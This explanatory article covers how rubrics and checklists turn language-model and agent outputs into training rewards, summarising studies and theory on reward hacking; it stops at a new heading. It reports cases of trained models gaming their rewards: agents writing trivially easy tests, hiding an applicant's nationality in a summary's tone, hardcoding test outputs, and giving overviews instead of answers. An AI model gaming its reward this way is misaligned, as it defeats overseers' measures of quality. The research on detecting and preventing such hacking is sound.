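# Rubrics and checklists for judging AI agents under training pressure

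## How a rubric turns an agent's steps into a reward

A rubric is a written set of criteria for judging work, usually with a weight on each criterion. Rubrics come from educational measurement, where they help different graders mark the same essay in the same way. AI developers now use them to grade the output of language models, and increasingly to train the models. A second language model checks the output against the criteria, the checks add up to a score, and training pushes the first model to raise that score.

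Researchers disagree about whether a written list makes the grading model more accurate and less biased than a request for a single overall score. They also disagree about whether a model trained on the list learns to do the work well or only to satisfy the list. Most of the controlled experiments test single answers to medical and scientific questions. Fewer test agents, which act many times before they finish, and results from one setting may not carry over to the other.

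### Agents, steps and judges

An agent is a language model that works on a task by taking a series of actions, such as calling a software tool, clicking on a web page or editing code. A step is one action plus any reasoning the model writes just before it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known test of agents in customer service. In its airline half, the agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy, and can read or change a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.

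Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that only one final state of the database was correct. A simple program could then score the agent by checking whether the agent reached that state and gave the customer the necessary information. Most work has no such answer key, so for a medical explanation or a research report, developers use a judge, a language model that reads the output and scores it (some papers call it the verifier). Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* describes the usual set-ups, in which the judge either picks the better of two responses or rates one response on a scale, sometimes with a reference answer for comparison. Wolfe also lists known biases of judges, including a preference for longer responses, for responses in a particular position in the prompt, and for the judge's own writing.

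In holistic judging, the judge gives one overall score or preference. A rubric splits the judgment into items, one per criterion. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which grade several dimensions of quality independently, from atomic rubrics, which turn each criterion into a statement that is either true or false of the output. A rubric of yes-or-no items is a checklist. The survey also separates rubrics for the final output from rubrics for the intermediate steps, and agents can need both.

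### From a list of items to one number

Training needs a single number, so something has to combine the items. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out two ways of doing it. In explicit aggregation the judge checks each item separately, and the reward is the weighted average:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y$ is the model's output, $w_j$ is the weight of item $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the output meets item $j$ and 0 if not. With positive weights, dividing by their sum keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so scores are comparable across tasks with different numbers of items. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 items for each question and label each one by importance. "Essential" items had a weight of 1.0, "important" ones 0.7 and "optional" ones 0.3.

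They also included "pitfall" items at 0.9, worded so that avoiding an error earns the credit. These are absence items, which reward an output for being correct or for avoiding something, such as a false claim. Presence items instead reward an output for containing something, such as a dosage or a warning.

In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole rubric at once, including importance labels, and returns one overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues used ratings from 1 to 10 and rescaled them to between 0 and 1. No formula computes the rating from the items, so the judge may ignore an item or lower the rating for a fault the rubric doesn't list. This avoids hand-tuned weights but makes scores harder to explain.

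Explicit aggregation can go wrong when applied to an agent's steps, as this constructed example shows. A customer has booked the same flight twice and wants to cancel the booking without the seats she paid extra for. One agent looks up the bookings, quotes the refund rule, asks "Shall I go ahead and cancel?", gets a yes, and cancels the wrong booking. Another looks up the bookings, sees two, and asks the customer which one she wants to keep. The judge scores each agent's work up to that point on the airline's four-item rubric.

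| Item | Weight | Cancels the wrong booking | Asks which to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the booking | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Quotes the refund rule | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Obtains confirmation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Calls the cancel tool with a valid booking number | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 8/8 | 2/8 |

The judge scored every line correctly, since the wrong booking has a valid number and the customer did say yes. Tighter wording would help a little. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to *τ-bench*, requires the agent to list the details of an action before asking for an explicit yes, which would give the customer a chance to spot the error.

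Whether adding the missing item fixes the rubric depends on how the airline words it. Suppose the new item is "cancels the booking the customer wanted cancelled", with weight $w$. Neither agent earns it, so the careless agent scores $8/(8+w)$ and the careful one $2/(8+w)$, and the careless agent stays ahead at any weight. An absence item, "does not cancel a booking the customer wants to keep", works better because the careful agent earns it and rises to $(2+w)/(8+w)$. Even then, asking scores higher than cancelling the wrong booking only if $w$ exceeds 6, which is twice the weight of the heaviest item on the list.

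A check on the final database, as in *τ-bench*, would catch the wrong cancellation. But Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can pass this check even if it acts without the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the policy. The four-item rubric would catch that violation.

### What training does with the number

The model in training is the policy, so called because researchers treat it as a rule for choosing answers or actions. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that much rubric work uses, the policy makes several attempts at the same task and the judge scores each one. The algorithm then computes how far each score $r_i$ stands above or below its group:

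$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

The update makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. A cap on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model keep the updates small. Then the updated policy makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats over thousands of tasks.

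Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the flight task. One cancels the right booking, one cancels the wrong booking, and two ask which to keep. Both cancellations meet every item on the checklist and score 1, while the two attempts that ask score 0.25 each. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.375, so $A$ is +1 for each cancellation and −1 for each attempt that asks. The update makes cancelling without asking more likely, and it reinforces cancelling the wrong booking as much as cancelling the right one.

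The training procedure compares scores without access to what the airline meant by them. If one attempt in a group of sixteen happens to contain a phrase that the judge overrates, training makes that attempt more likely, so the phrase appears more often in the next round and the judge overrates it again. This can happen without anyone, including the model, planning it. Over a long run, training searches for whatever the judge overrates as well as for better work. A judge can therefore look quite accurate on ordinary outputs and still be a poor target for training, because training shifts the outputs toward ones the judge gets wrong.

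The training reward, or proxy reward, is the score that the policy learns to raise. Reward hacking means raising the training reward while the intended quality stalls or falls. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, warn that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. In one run described in their supplement, the score from a helpfulness reward model kept climbing while the policy got worse at Codeforces programming problems. That reward model gave one overall score instead of scoring separate items, so holistic scoring can also be hacked. For the final DeepSeek-R1 model, they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in the second reinforcement-learning stage.

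To notice reward hacking, one needs a second measurement that training never touches. This is the reference score, a score from stronger or independent judges that serves only to check whether quality really rose. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, take theirs from a panel of three leading models from different developers. They are careful to call the panel a stronger reference and not the truth. Their comparison separates two causes of trouble:

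- **Judge error**: the judge credits an item that the output did not meet. The panel applies the same rubric to the same outputs, so any difference between its score and the training reward comes from the judging.
- **Rubric gap**: the judge scores the items correctly, but they leave out something that matters. Judges who share the rubric share its gaps, so Mahmoud and colleagues look for these by asking strong judges to compare outputs without the rubric.

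The flight example shows a rubric gap. It would also contain a judge error if the agent wrote "you qualify under our refund policy" without quoting the rule and the judge ticked the item anyway. A better judge would withhold those two points, but it would still give full marks to an agent that quoted the rule correctly and then cancelled the wrong booking.

### Why judge the steps at all

Many developers score only the end result when a program can check it. But an agent may take dozens of steps, and a single final score does not show which of them helped. *ARCO* (2026), which presents a method for generating rubrics step by step, argues that such a signal is too coarse for assigning credit. The problem is worse when success is rare. If every attempt in a group fails and scores 0, none scores above the average, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. *TRCA* (2026) applies rubric items to each action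 for this reason. Scoring only the end result can also reward luck. An agent that picks one of two duplicate bookings at random will be right half the time. Chen and colleagues also describe "spurious reasoning", where a model reaches a correct answer by faulty logic.

Even when each step is scored separately, the credit it receives can depend on later scores. The step-level version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* credits each step with the sum of its own normalised reward and those of all later steps. This makes sense because the benefit of a good early step often appears later, but it also lets training reinforce an early step because it makes a later score easier to get.

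Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied this danger in the Google DeepMind paper *MONA*. They define multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that gets high reward only by combining two or more steps. In one of their experiments, an agent built on Gemini 1.5 Flash first writes ten test cases for a programming problem. A language model grades whether the tests are valid and correct, but not how much of the problem they cover. The agent then writes a program and earns reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very easy tests. Its reward went up, but its programs did badly on held-out tests it had not written.

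Their remedy is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA. "Myopic" means that training on a step ignores every later reward. Foresight comes instead from an overseer, who forecasts how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The reward for action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ is

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s_i, a_i) = r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. An easy test now earns only what the grader thinks of it as a test, and the points it would make available later no longer count. With the same graders and the same information, the MONA agents reached a lower measured reward than the ordinary ones and wrote better programs by the held-out tests.

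The approval has to be based on a forecast of a step's usefulness, not on its observed result. In a second experiment, an agent rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan, in a setting where knowing the nationality raised the reward. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the forecast with the result of letting a frozen model finish the task, the agent learned to encode the nationality in the tone of its summary, and the reward hack returned. The overseer could be a person, a hand-written function or another model, so a step rubric could presumably provide the approval, as long as its items cover whether a step looks useful and not how things turned out.

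MONA removes the incentive for schemes that span several steps, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it does not address a single step shaped to please the judge. In their programming task, the agent could still write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. They also note that letting an agent explain its action before the overseer rates it can make single-step hacking more likely, which is a concern for any judge that reads the reasoning along with the action. The flight example has the same weakness, because the call to the cancel tool earns its 3 points immediately. They advise keeping each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. They do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, since it can reduce performance and developers could still detect and patch most hacks.

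A step-level reward depends heavily on how well the judge scores individual steps, and there are three broad views on how it should score them. Some researchers, including Gunjal and colleagues, hold that explicit, task-specific criteria give a better and steadier reward than one overall score. Others, including Mahmoud and colleagues, answer that a rubric is still only a proxy for quality, and that a policy under enough training pressure will learn to satisfy the items without serving their purpose. A third group holds that a list of criteria can't capture everything that makes work good, so an overall judgment should set the reward, or at least be able to overrule the list.

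## The case for rubrics: narrow questions make a better reward

A narrow rubric item leaves the judge less to decide than an overall score does. To rate an answer about kidney stones from 1 to 10, a judge has to decide which qualities count, how much each one counts and where a 6 ends and a 7 begins, and it may decide differently for the next answer. It has much less to decide if it only checks whether the answer names a CT scan without contrast as the most sensitive test, which is one of the sample items Gunjal and colleagues gave to the model that wrote their rubrics. Defenders of rubrics argue that if the reward depends less on the judge's preferences, the policy should learn more about the task and less about those preferences.

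Overall scores from model judges are unreliable where quality is a matter of opinion. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared panels of models with panels of people on a 0–5 scale, using a reliability measure that equals 1 when raters agree perfectly. On the similarity of two sentences, a fairly objective matter, the models reached 0.97 and the people 0.98. On the quality of summaries, the people reached 0.93 but the models only 0.57. Splitting "is this a good summary?" into yes-or-no items is an attempt to make a subjective task more like an objective one. Chen and colleagues cite work by Mallinar and others (2026) in which raters agreed significantly more after such a split. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), the developers of those language models turned to yes-or-no items because, while writing descriptions for five-point scales, they found that some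 criteria could not be divided into five levels that even human experts could apply accurately.

The evidence on yes-or-no grading for agents is mixed. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) had people and model judges grade reports by research agents. Agreement between them was about 20 points higher with two grades than with three, partly because two grades leave fewer ways to disagree. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) recommends keeping a middle verdict when judging agents' tool calls, because judges use it when they are unsure and a forced yes or no hides that uncertainty.

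Rubrics also allow partial credit, an advantage that Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues stress in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*. An answer that meets three of eight criteria scores higher than one that meets none, so training has something to reinforce even when every attempt falls short. Developers can read a rubric, see which criteria a policy keeps failing and rewrite any that are bad. Rubrics can also supply expert knowledge that a judge lacks. Physicians wrote the 48,562 yes-or-no criteria for HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations. A judge needs far less medical knowledge to check an answer for a listed fact than to notice unprompted that the fact is missing.

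### Training on a rubric instead of a score

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, tested whether these advantages survive training. They collected about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 scientific ones, each with a reference answer. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics from the reference answers, and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones. The rubrics averaged 7.5 items, close to the minimum of seven. They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which wrote 16 answers to each question for GPT-4o-mini to score.

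The rubrics were not always good. One science question is about whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and what effect "immulcifiers" would have, apparently a garbling of "emulsifiers". The rubric sensibly gives the most weight to naming ethanol and explaining polarity, but it also gives fairly high weight to explaining how "immulcifiers" work, so a policy earns credit for treating the word as real.

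Gunjal and colleagues compared five rewards:

- a direct score from 1 to 10, with only the question and the answer in view
- a score from 1 to 10 against the reference answer
- a generic rubric, with the same four equally weighted items for every question: correct, complete, concise and helpful
- the question's own rubric with explicit aggregation
- the question's own rubric with implicit aggregation

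Implicit aggregation performed best, with relative gains over direct scoring of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The generic rubric did worse than the specific ones, which Gunjal and colleagues attribute to the fact that it didn't cover what each question required.

The win for implicit aggregation complicates the argument for narrow questions, because the judge in that arm still gave a single rating and was told to consider the items "holistically". The result is good evidence for showing a judge specific criteria, but weaker evidence for asking it yes-or-no questions and adding up the answers. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that fixed weights can be brittle. Later experiments varied the aggregation more directly. For example, *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shifts training pressure towards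 the items a policy can currently learn from.

The 31% on HealthBench may also be inflated, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward during training and graded the finished policies. A policy that had learned to exploit its grading errors would have scored higher without giving better medical answers. GPQA-Diamond mostly avoids this problem because it has fixed answers, so the 7% is more trustworthy.

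Another experiment measures the value of the rubric separately from that of the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Direct score | 23.9 |
| Score against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
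| Model-written rubric, from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8 |

The best rubric beat direct scoring by 12 points, but giving the judge a reference answer without any rubric produced 7.8 of those points. Gunjal and colleagues describe even the weakest rubric arm as significantly better than scoring against a reference, but a difference of 0.3 points on 1,000 conversations hardly supports that. A fairer comparison is between the two arms that had both the reference answer and a model's help in using it. There the rubric added about four points (35.9 against 31.7). For scale, OpenAI reports 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for its reasoning model o3 on the full benchmark.

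The table also complicates the claim about expert knowledge. Physicians' rubrics did slightly worse than a model's, even though physicians had also written the test criteria. In a companion test, Qwen-7B-Instruct, a model about as small as the policy, wrote rubrics without reference answers, and the policy trained on them still scored 31.9. Almost no outside expertise went into those rubrics, so the result strongly supports itemising. It also means that much of the benefit probably came from making the judge attend to specifics, and less from adding medical knowledge the judge lacked. *ClinAlign* (2026) objects that the main medical dataset consists largely of exam-style questions and does not draw on physicians' practical expertise.

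### Help for small judges

If narrow questions are easier, weak judges should gain the most from them. To test this, Gunjal and colleagues took 3,027 HealthBench answers that clinicians had approved and had the model o3 damage each one, for example by removing a dosage, a safety warning or the advice on when to see a doctor. People then screened the damaged versions to confirm they were worse. Judges of several sizes scored both versions from 1 to 10, with and without a rubric, and a judge succeeded on a pair if it scored the original higher.

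Every judge did better with the rubric, and the smallest improved the most. Rubrics written from reference answers helped more than rubrics written without them, though both beat direct scoring. The test suits rubrics because a list of required contents would expose a missing dosage or warning. The reference answers were presumably also the approved answers that the judges had to prefer. A tie counted as a failure, so a judge without a rubric got no credit if it gave both versions an 8.

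A rubric helps training only if a small judge using it produces a better policy. Gunjal and colleagues repeated their medical training with four judges, and the resulting policies scored as follows.

| Judge during training | Rubric in view (%) | Direct score (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9 | 25.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 26.2 | 25.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 25.0 | 24.9 | 0.1 |
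| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 26.7 | 22.0 | 4.7 |

The smallest judge gained most, and with a rubric it came close to GPT-4o-mini. But the next smallest gained almost nothing, and the 7B judge trained a better policy than the 14B one, which suggests that differences of a point or two are noise. Gunjal and colleagues also report that rubrics made results more consistent across judges, but the gap between the best and worst judge shrank only from 3.4 points to 2.9. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) likewise found that checklists helped small judges only slightly when they compared two answers.

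### Checklists against other sources of reward

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, moved from exam questions to ordinary requests. They took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write a checklist for each. When asked directly for a checklist, the model tended to restate the instruction in pieces. So they first had four smaller models attempt each task, then asked Qwen to list all the ways such attempts could fail and rate the importance of each item from 0 to 100.

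The judge, again the 72B model, scored each checklist item from 0 to 100 instead of marking it pass or fail. Viswanathan and colleagues averaged 25 such scores per item to reduce noise. Where a short program could check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains a given word, they averaged the program's result with the judge's score. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each instruction. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the model on them with direct preference optimization, which makes the higher-scoring answer in a pair more likely and the other less likely.

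They then replaced the checklist with other rewards. Two were Skywork and ArmoRM, reward models trained on preference data to give an answer a single score. Another was UltraFeedback, which prompts a judge to rate four fixed qualities, such as truthfulness and helpfulness. In the last, the same 72B judge gave each answer 25 overall scores, using a nearly identical prompt without the checklist.

| Source of the reward | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
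|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 69.1 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
| Same judge, overall score | 68.9 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The first three columns measure how well the model meets explicit requirements. IFEval uses strict scoring, and FollowBench reports the share of constraints met. The last two columns give win rates on general requests, with the AlpacaEval win rate corrected for length.

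The bottom two rows are the best evidence for itemising in any of these studies. With the same judge, the checklist does better on all five benchmarks, by 3 to 8 points, although it also benefits from program checks and from 25 scores per item instead of 25 for the whole answer. In one example, a user asks for a Spanish translation of a greeting. Without a checklist, the judge gives 100 both to a correct translation and to a string of fragments in several languages. With the checklist, the judge's average scores are 95.2 for the translation and 0 for the fragments. However, the program that checked for Spanish mistakenly passed the fragments as well as the translation.

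The title's claim about reward models is only partly supported. The checklist was the only reward that improved on the starting model on every benchmark, but the gain on strict IFEval was 0.1 points, and Viswanathan and colleagues say small differences on that benchmark are probably noise. The Skywork reward model did better on general requests, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. Checklists did best on benchmarks that count how many requirements a response meets, roughly as expected, since the checklist reward also counts requirements.

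Skywork was also better than checklist scores at picking the preferred of two answers in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. It chose correctly on 89.9% of the hard chat examples and 93.0% of the safety examples, compared with 80.7% and 71.4% for checklist scores. But training with Skywork lowered the policy's scores on IFEval and FollowBench, though it raised them on InFoBench. A reward's accuracy on a fixed set of answers therefore did not reliably predict what the policy would learn from it. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that their checklist method is no substitute for safety training.

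They also ran into reward hacking early on. Some policies learned to write a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, which apparently satisfied the checklist items. They fixed this by adding a "universal requirement" to every checklist, at the maximum weight, that the answer address the request directly, leave out irrelevant material and suit the context. That requirement is a broad judgment with several parts, much closer to an overall score than to a narrow question. The fix worked here, but it may not work under GRPO, whose repeated rounds of new answers apply more pressure than training on one fixed batch of answer pairs.

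Another option is to train a judge to use rubrics. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a rubric-based reward model that beat others of its size by 6.8%, and policies trained with it improved by 2.9% on average in instruction following and biomedicine.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

How Viswanathan and colleagues obtained their checklist items made a large difference. Checklists written straight from the instruction left the policy slightly worse on IFEval than before training, while checklists written from sample answers improved it. Their samples came from weak models and exposed common failures. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue for sampling from the strongest models available, because a training reward does most of its harm by misranking the best answers.

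Their argument is mathematical. Measure the true quality of an answer by its rank among the starting policy's own answers, so that 0.9 means better than 90% of them. Let $f$ be the function that turns true quality into training reward, with the rewards also spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true quality to expect after training is then a weighted average:

$$\int_0^1 w(u)\, f^{-1}(u)\, du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\, dv}$$

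Here $u$ is the training reward, $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true quality of an answer with that reward, $w(u)$ is the weight such answers carry, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. A small $\beta$ means hard training. The exponential gives high-reward answers extra weight, which grows as $\beta$ shrinks. The top tenth of answers carries 15% of the total weight when $\beta = 1$ and 63% when $\beta = 0.1$. Under hard training, a reward that misranks bad answers therefore does little harm, while one that misranks the best answers can ruin the result. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reward ranking only the top 10% correctly brings the policy close to the best achievable win rate at moderate drift.

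This fits the flight example, where the right and wrong cancellations tied at the top of the scale. But the theory assumes that the training reward depends only on true quality, so two equally good answers always get the same reward. It therefore doesn't cover a judge that overrates a particular phrase or format, and much reward hacking exploits this kind of error.

To make rubrics better at separating strong answers, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 draft a rubric from each prompt. They used it to score a pool of strong answers, then asked GPT-4.1 what set the top two apart. The differences became new or revised rubric items, and the process was repeated. In one case, two answers about a girl with a dangerous blood clot behind the eye tied at 18 points out of 20. The revised rubric included an item for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis and another for mentioning further nerves at risk.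 Only one answer had both, and it won 25 to 22 out of 27. The losing answer had explained more fully how the infection spread, but the rubric had no item for that.

They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using GPT-4.1-mini to check the items. For comparison, in the health domain they also trained a conventional reward model on GPT-4.1's preferences. The win rates below are against Qwen3-8B, a finished version of the same model.

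| Reward in the health domain | Win rate (%) | HealthBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward model, policy's own answers | 26.8 | 30.4 |
| First-draft rubric | 21.7 | 30.0 |
| Refined on one pair from a weaker model | 22.4 | 29.1 |
| Refined on one strong pair | 26.5 | 31.6 |
| Refined on four strong pairs | 31.4 | 33.5 |
| Refined on four strong pairs from varied models | 34.4 | 35.1 |

A first-draft rubric did worse than the reward model, which gives one overall score. Only the rubrics refined on several pairs of strong answers clearly outperformed it. The reward model was a modest baseline, since Zhang and colleagues trained it on a few thousand comparisons and others have used millions. Refining the rubric on varied strong answers also gave the best results in finance, where the win rate rose from 37.2% with the first draft to 49.6%.

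GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and decided who won, so the win rates partly measure how well a rubric transmits GPT-4.1's preferences. Zhang and colleagues chose this set-up to isolate the effect of the sample answers. Scores on HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, rose as well. But those scores also come from a rubric, and later studies found that such gains can reverse under judges that aren't given a rubric.

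Consistent with the theory, refinement helped on pairs of strong answers. Agreement between rubric and GPT-4.1 rose from 40.3% with the first draft to 49.2% after refinement with four strong pairs, counting ties as errors, so even the best rubrics failed to pick GPT-4.1's favourite in about half of these pairs. Using varied models raised agreement to only 47.9%, but those rubrics trained better policies, so accuracy on strong answers can't be the whole explanation. In longer training runs, policies trained on first-draft rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, both in win rate and on the professional benchmarks. With rubrics from varied strong answers, the gains lasted much longer before over-optimization set in.

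## The case against: training teaches the items and not their purpose

Zhang and colleagues improved their rubrics by adding items, yet the losing answer about the blood clot still earned nothing for explaining more fully how the infection spread. Critics of rubric rewards think such omissions will always remain, because a rubric is a finite list and there seems to be no end to the ways work can be good or bad. The omissions matter little when a teacher marks an essay whose writer never practised against the marking scheme, but a policy trains against its rubric for thousands of rounds and tends to replace whatever earns no points with whatever does. It may learn to produce what the items describe while losing the qualities they were supposed to indicate. Better judging alone wouldn't prevent this, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that even a strong judge can favour worse answers when the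 rubric leaves out important failures.

### Ten units of effort

Suppose a policy divides ten units of effort between a quality the rubric lists, $a$, and one it omits, $b$. The rubric score is $a$, but the true value of the work is $\sqrt{ab}$, so the work is worth nothing unless it has some of both qualities.

| Listed quality $a$ | Unlisted quality $b$ | Rubric score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
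| 1 | 9 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.0 |

If training starts at the top of the table, the score and the true value both rise until the middle row. After that, the true value falls. Moving from 5 and 5 to 9 and 1 raises the score from 5 to 9 but lowers the true value from 5 to 3. Because the score rises steadily throughout, it can't be used to detect the reversal.

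The result depends on the two qualities being complements. If the true value were $a + b$, shifting effort from one to the other would not change it. The result also depends on a fixed budget. If training made the policy more capable, so that it had 20 units of effort, even the nine-to-one split would give 18 and 2, with a true value of 6. A policy can therefore neglect an unlisted quality and still do better work than before. To show harm, critics need evidence that the budget is fairly tight or the neglect severe.

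### Paying for some tasks and not others

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed the human version of this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). When an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, and effort on one task makes effort on another harder, a bonus for the measured tasks also draws effort away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may drop whatever the tests leave out. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer can sometimes do better by paying a fixed wage than by rewarding only the measurable part of the job.

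That advice assumes that workers will do some of the unrewarded work anyway. A language model earns no wage and has no dislike of work, but it has habits from earlier training, such as staying on topic, which may last until something pushes against them. The closest equivalent of a weak bonus is a short training run or a strong penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a robot that has no such habits and pursues only its stated objective. The objective mentions only some of the attributes of the world that a person values, and all the attributes draw on a shared, limited resource. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimization converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed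 resources to increase a mentioned one, so the optimization would not have converged.

Their example is a content-recommendation system whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four values can add up to at most 100, so the best total is 20, with each attribute at 5. If the system optimizes only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero, those two end at about 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, the designer's true utility rose at first and later fell below its starting point, whichever two attributes the objective included.

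Another theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, each further increase in any attribute must bring less benefit or do more harm to the others, at least one attribute the objective doesn't mention must be able to get bad enough, and the robot must keep optimizing the same objective throughout.

Rubric training meets these conditions only in part. A word limit on answers or a cap on an agent's steps does create a shared budget. But some unlisted qualities accompany listed ones, since an answer can hardly recommend the right treatment consistently without some sound diagnosis. The theorems also assume that more of a listed attribute always raises the score, whereas a checklist score has a maximum. By step 600 of one training run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of prompts. The rubric score then provided no training signal on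 those prompts, so it could neither cause further losses nor reverse any earlier ones.

Developers also stop training early and penalise drift. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot can hold constant every attribute that its objective leaves out, gains on the objective become gains in true utility. A drift penalty attempts this only crudely, because it discourages improvements as well as damage. They also show that, under further assumptions, a person can keep utility rising by repeatedly updating the objective.

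### When is a proxy safe to optimize?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimizing a proxy could never make things worse. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, in the opposite order from the true reward:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

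Here $J$ is a policy's expected total reward. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, even though it omits the kitchen. Their rule of thumb is that omissions are safe if everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing included. The flight rubric fails this test because it omits cancelling the right booking, which matters more than any of its four items.

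The two-room proxy is safe only while the robot's choices are deterministic. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing scores 0.5 on the proxy, while one that always cleans the kitchen scores 0, but their true values are 0.5 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same value or ranks them all exactly as the true reward does. Looking only at policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't help. Useful unhackable proxies do exist for finite sets of policies.

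A language model samples its words, so it is a randomised policy, and nearly every rubric is hackable by this definition, as is nearly every other reward. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. A step judge fits that description if the "situation" includes everything the judge reads. A larger problem is that the definition counts policies that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues call it "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking. A looser definition from Laidlaw and others (2024), discussed in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse, by the true reward, than the reference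 policy. This is closer to what a developer needs to know, and whether a rubric is hackable in this sense depends on the rubric and the task.

Scoring an agent's steps adds a further risk, because it rewards the means along with the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can either stay at a useful intermediate stage or move on to its real goal. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, but the agent must then wait a very long time for another. Even a small reward for the intermediate stage can therefore make staying there the best policy. Similarly, the airline's agent might look up bookings over and over because every lookup earns points. But the result concerns average reward over an endless task, and a rubric that credits each item once per customer removes most of the incentive to repeat steps.

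### Does every finite list miss something?

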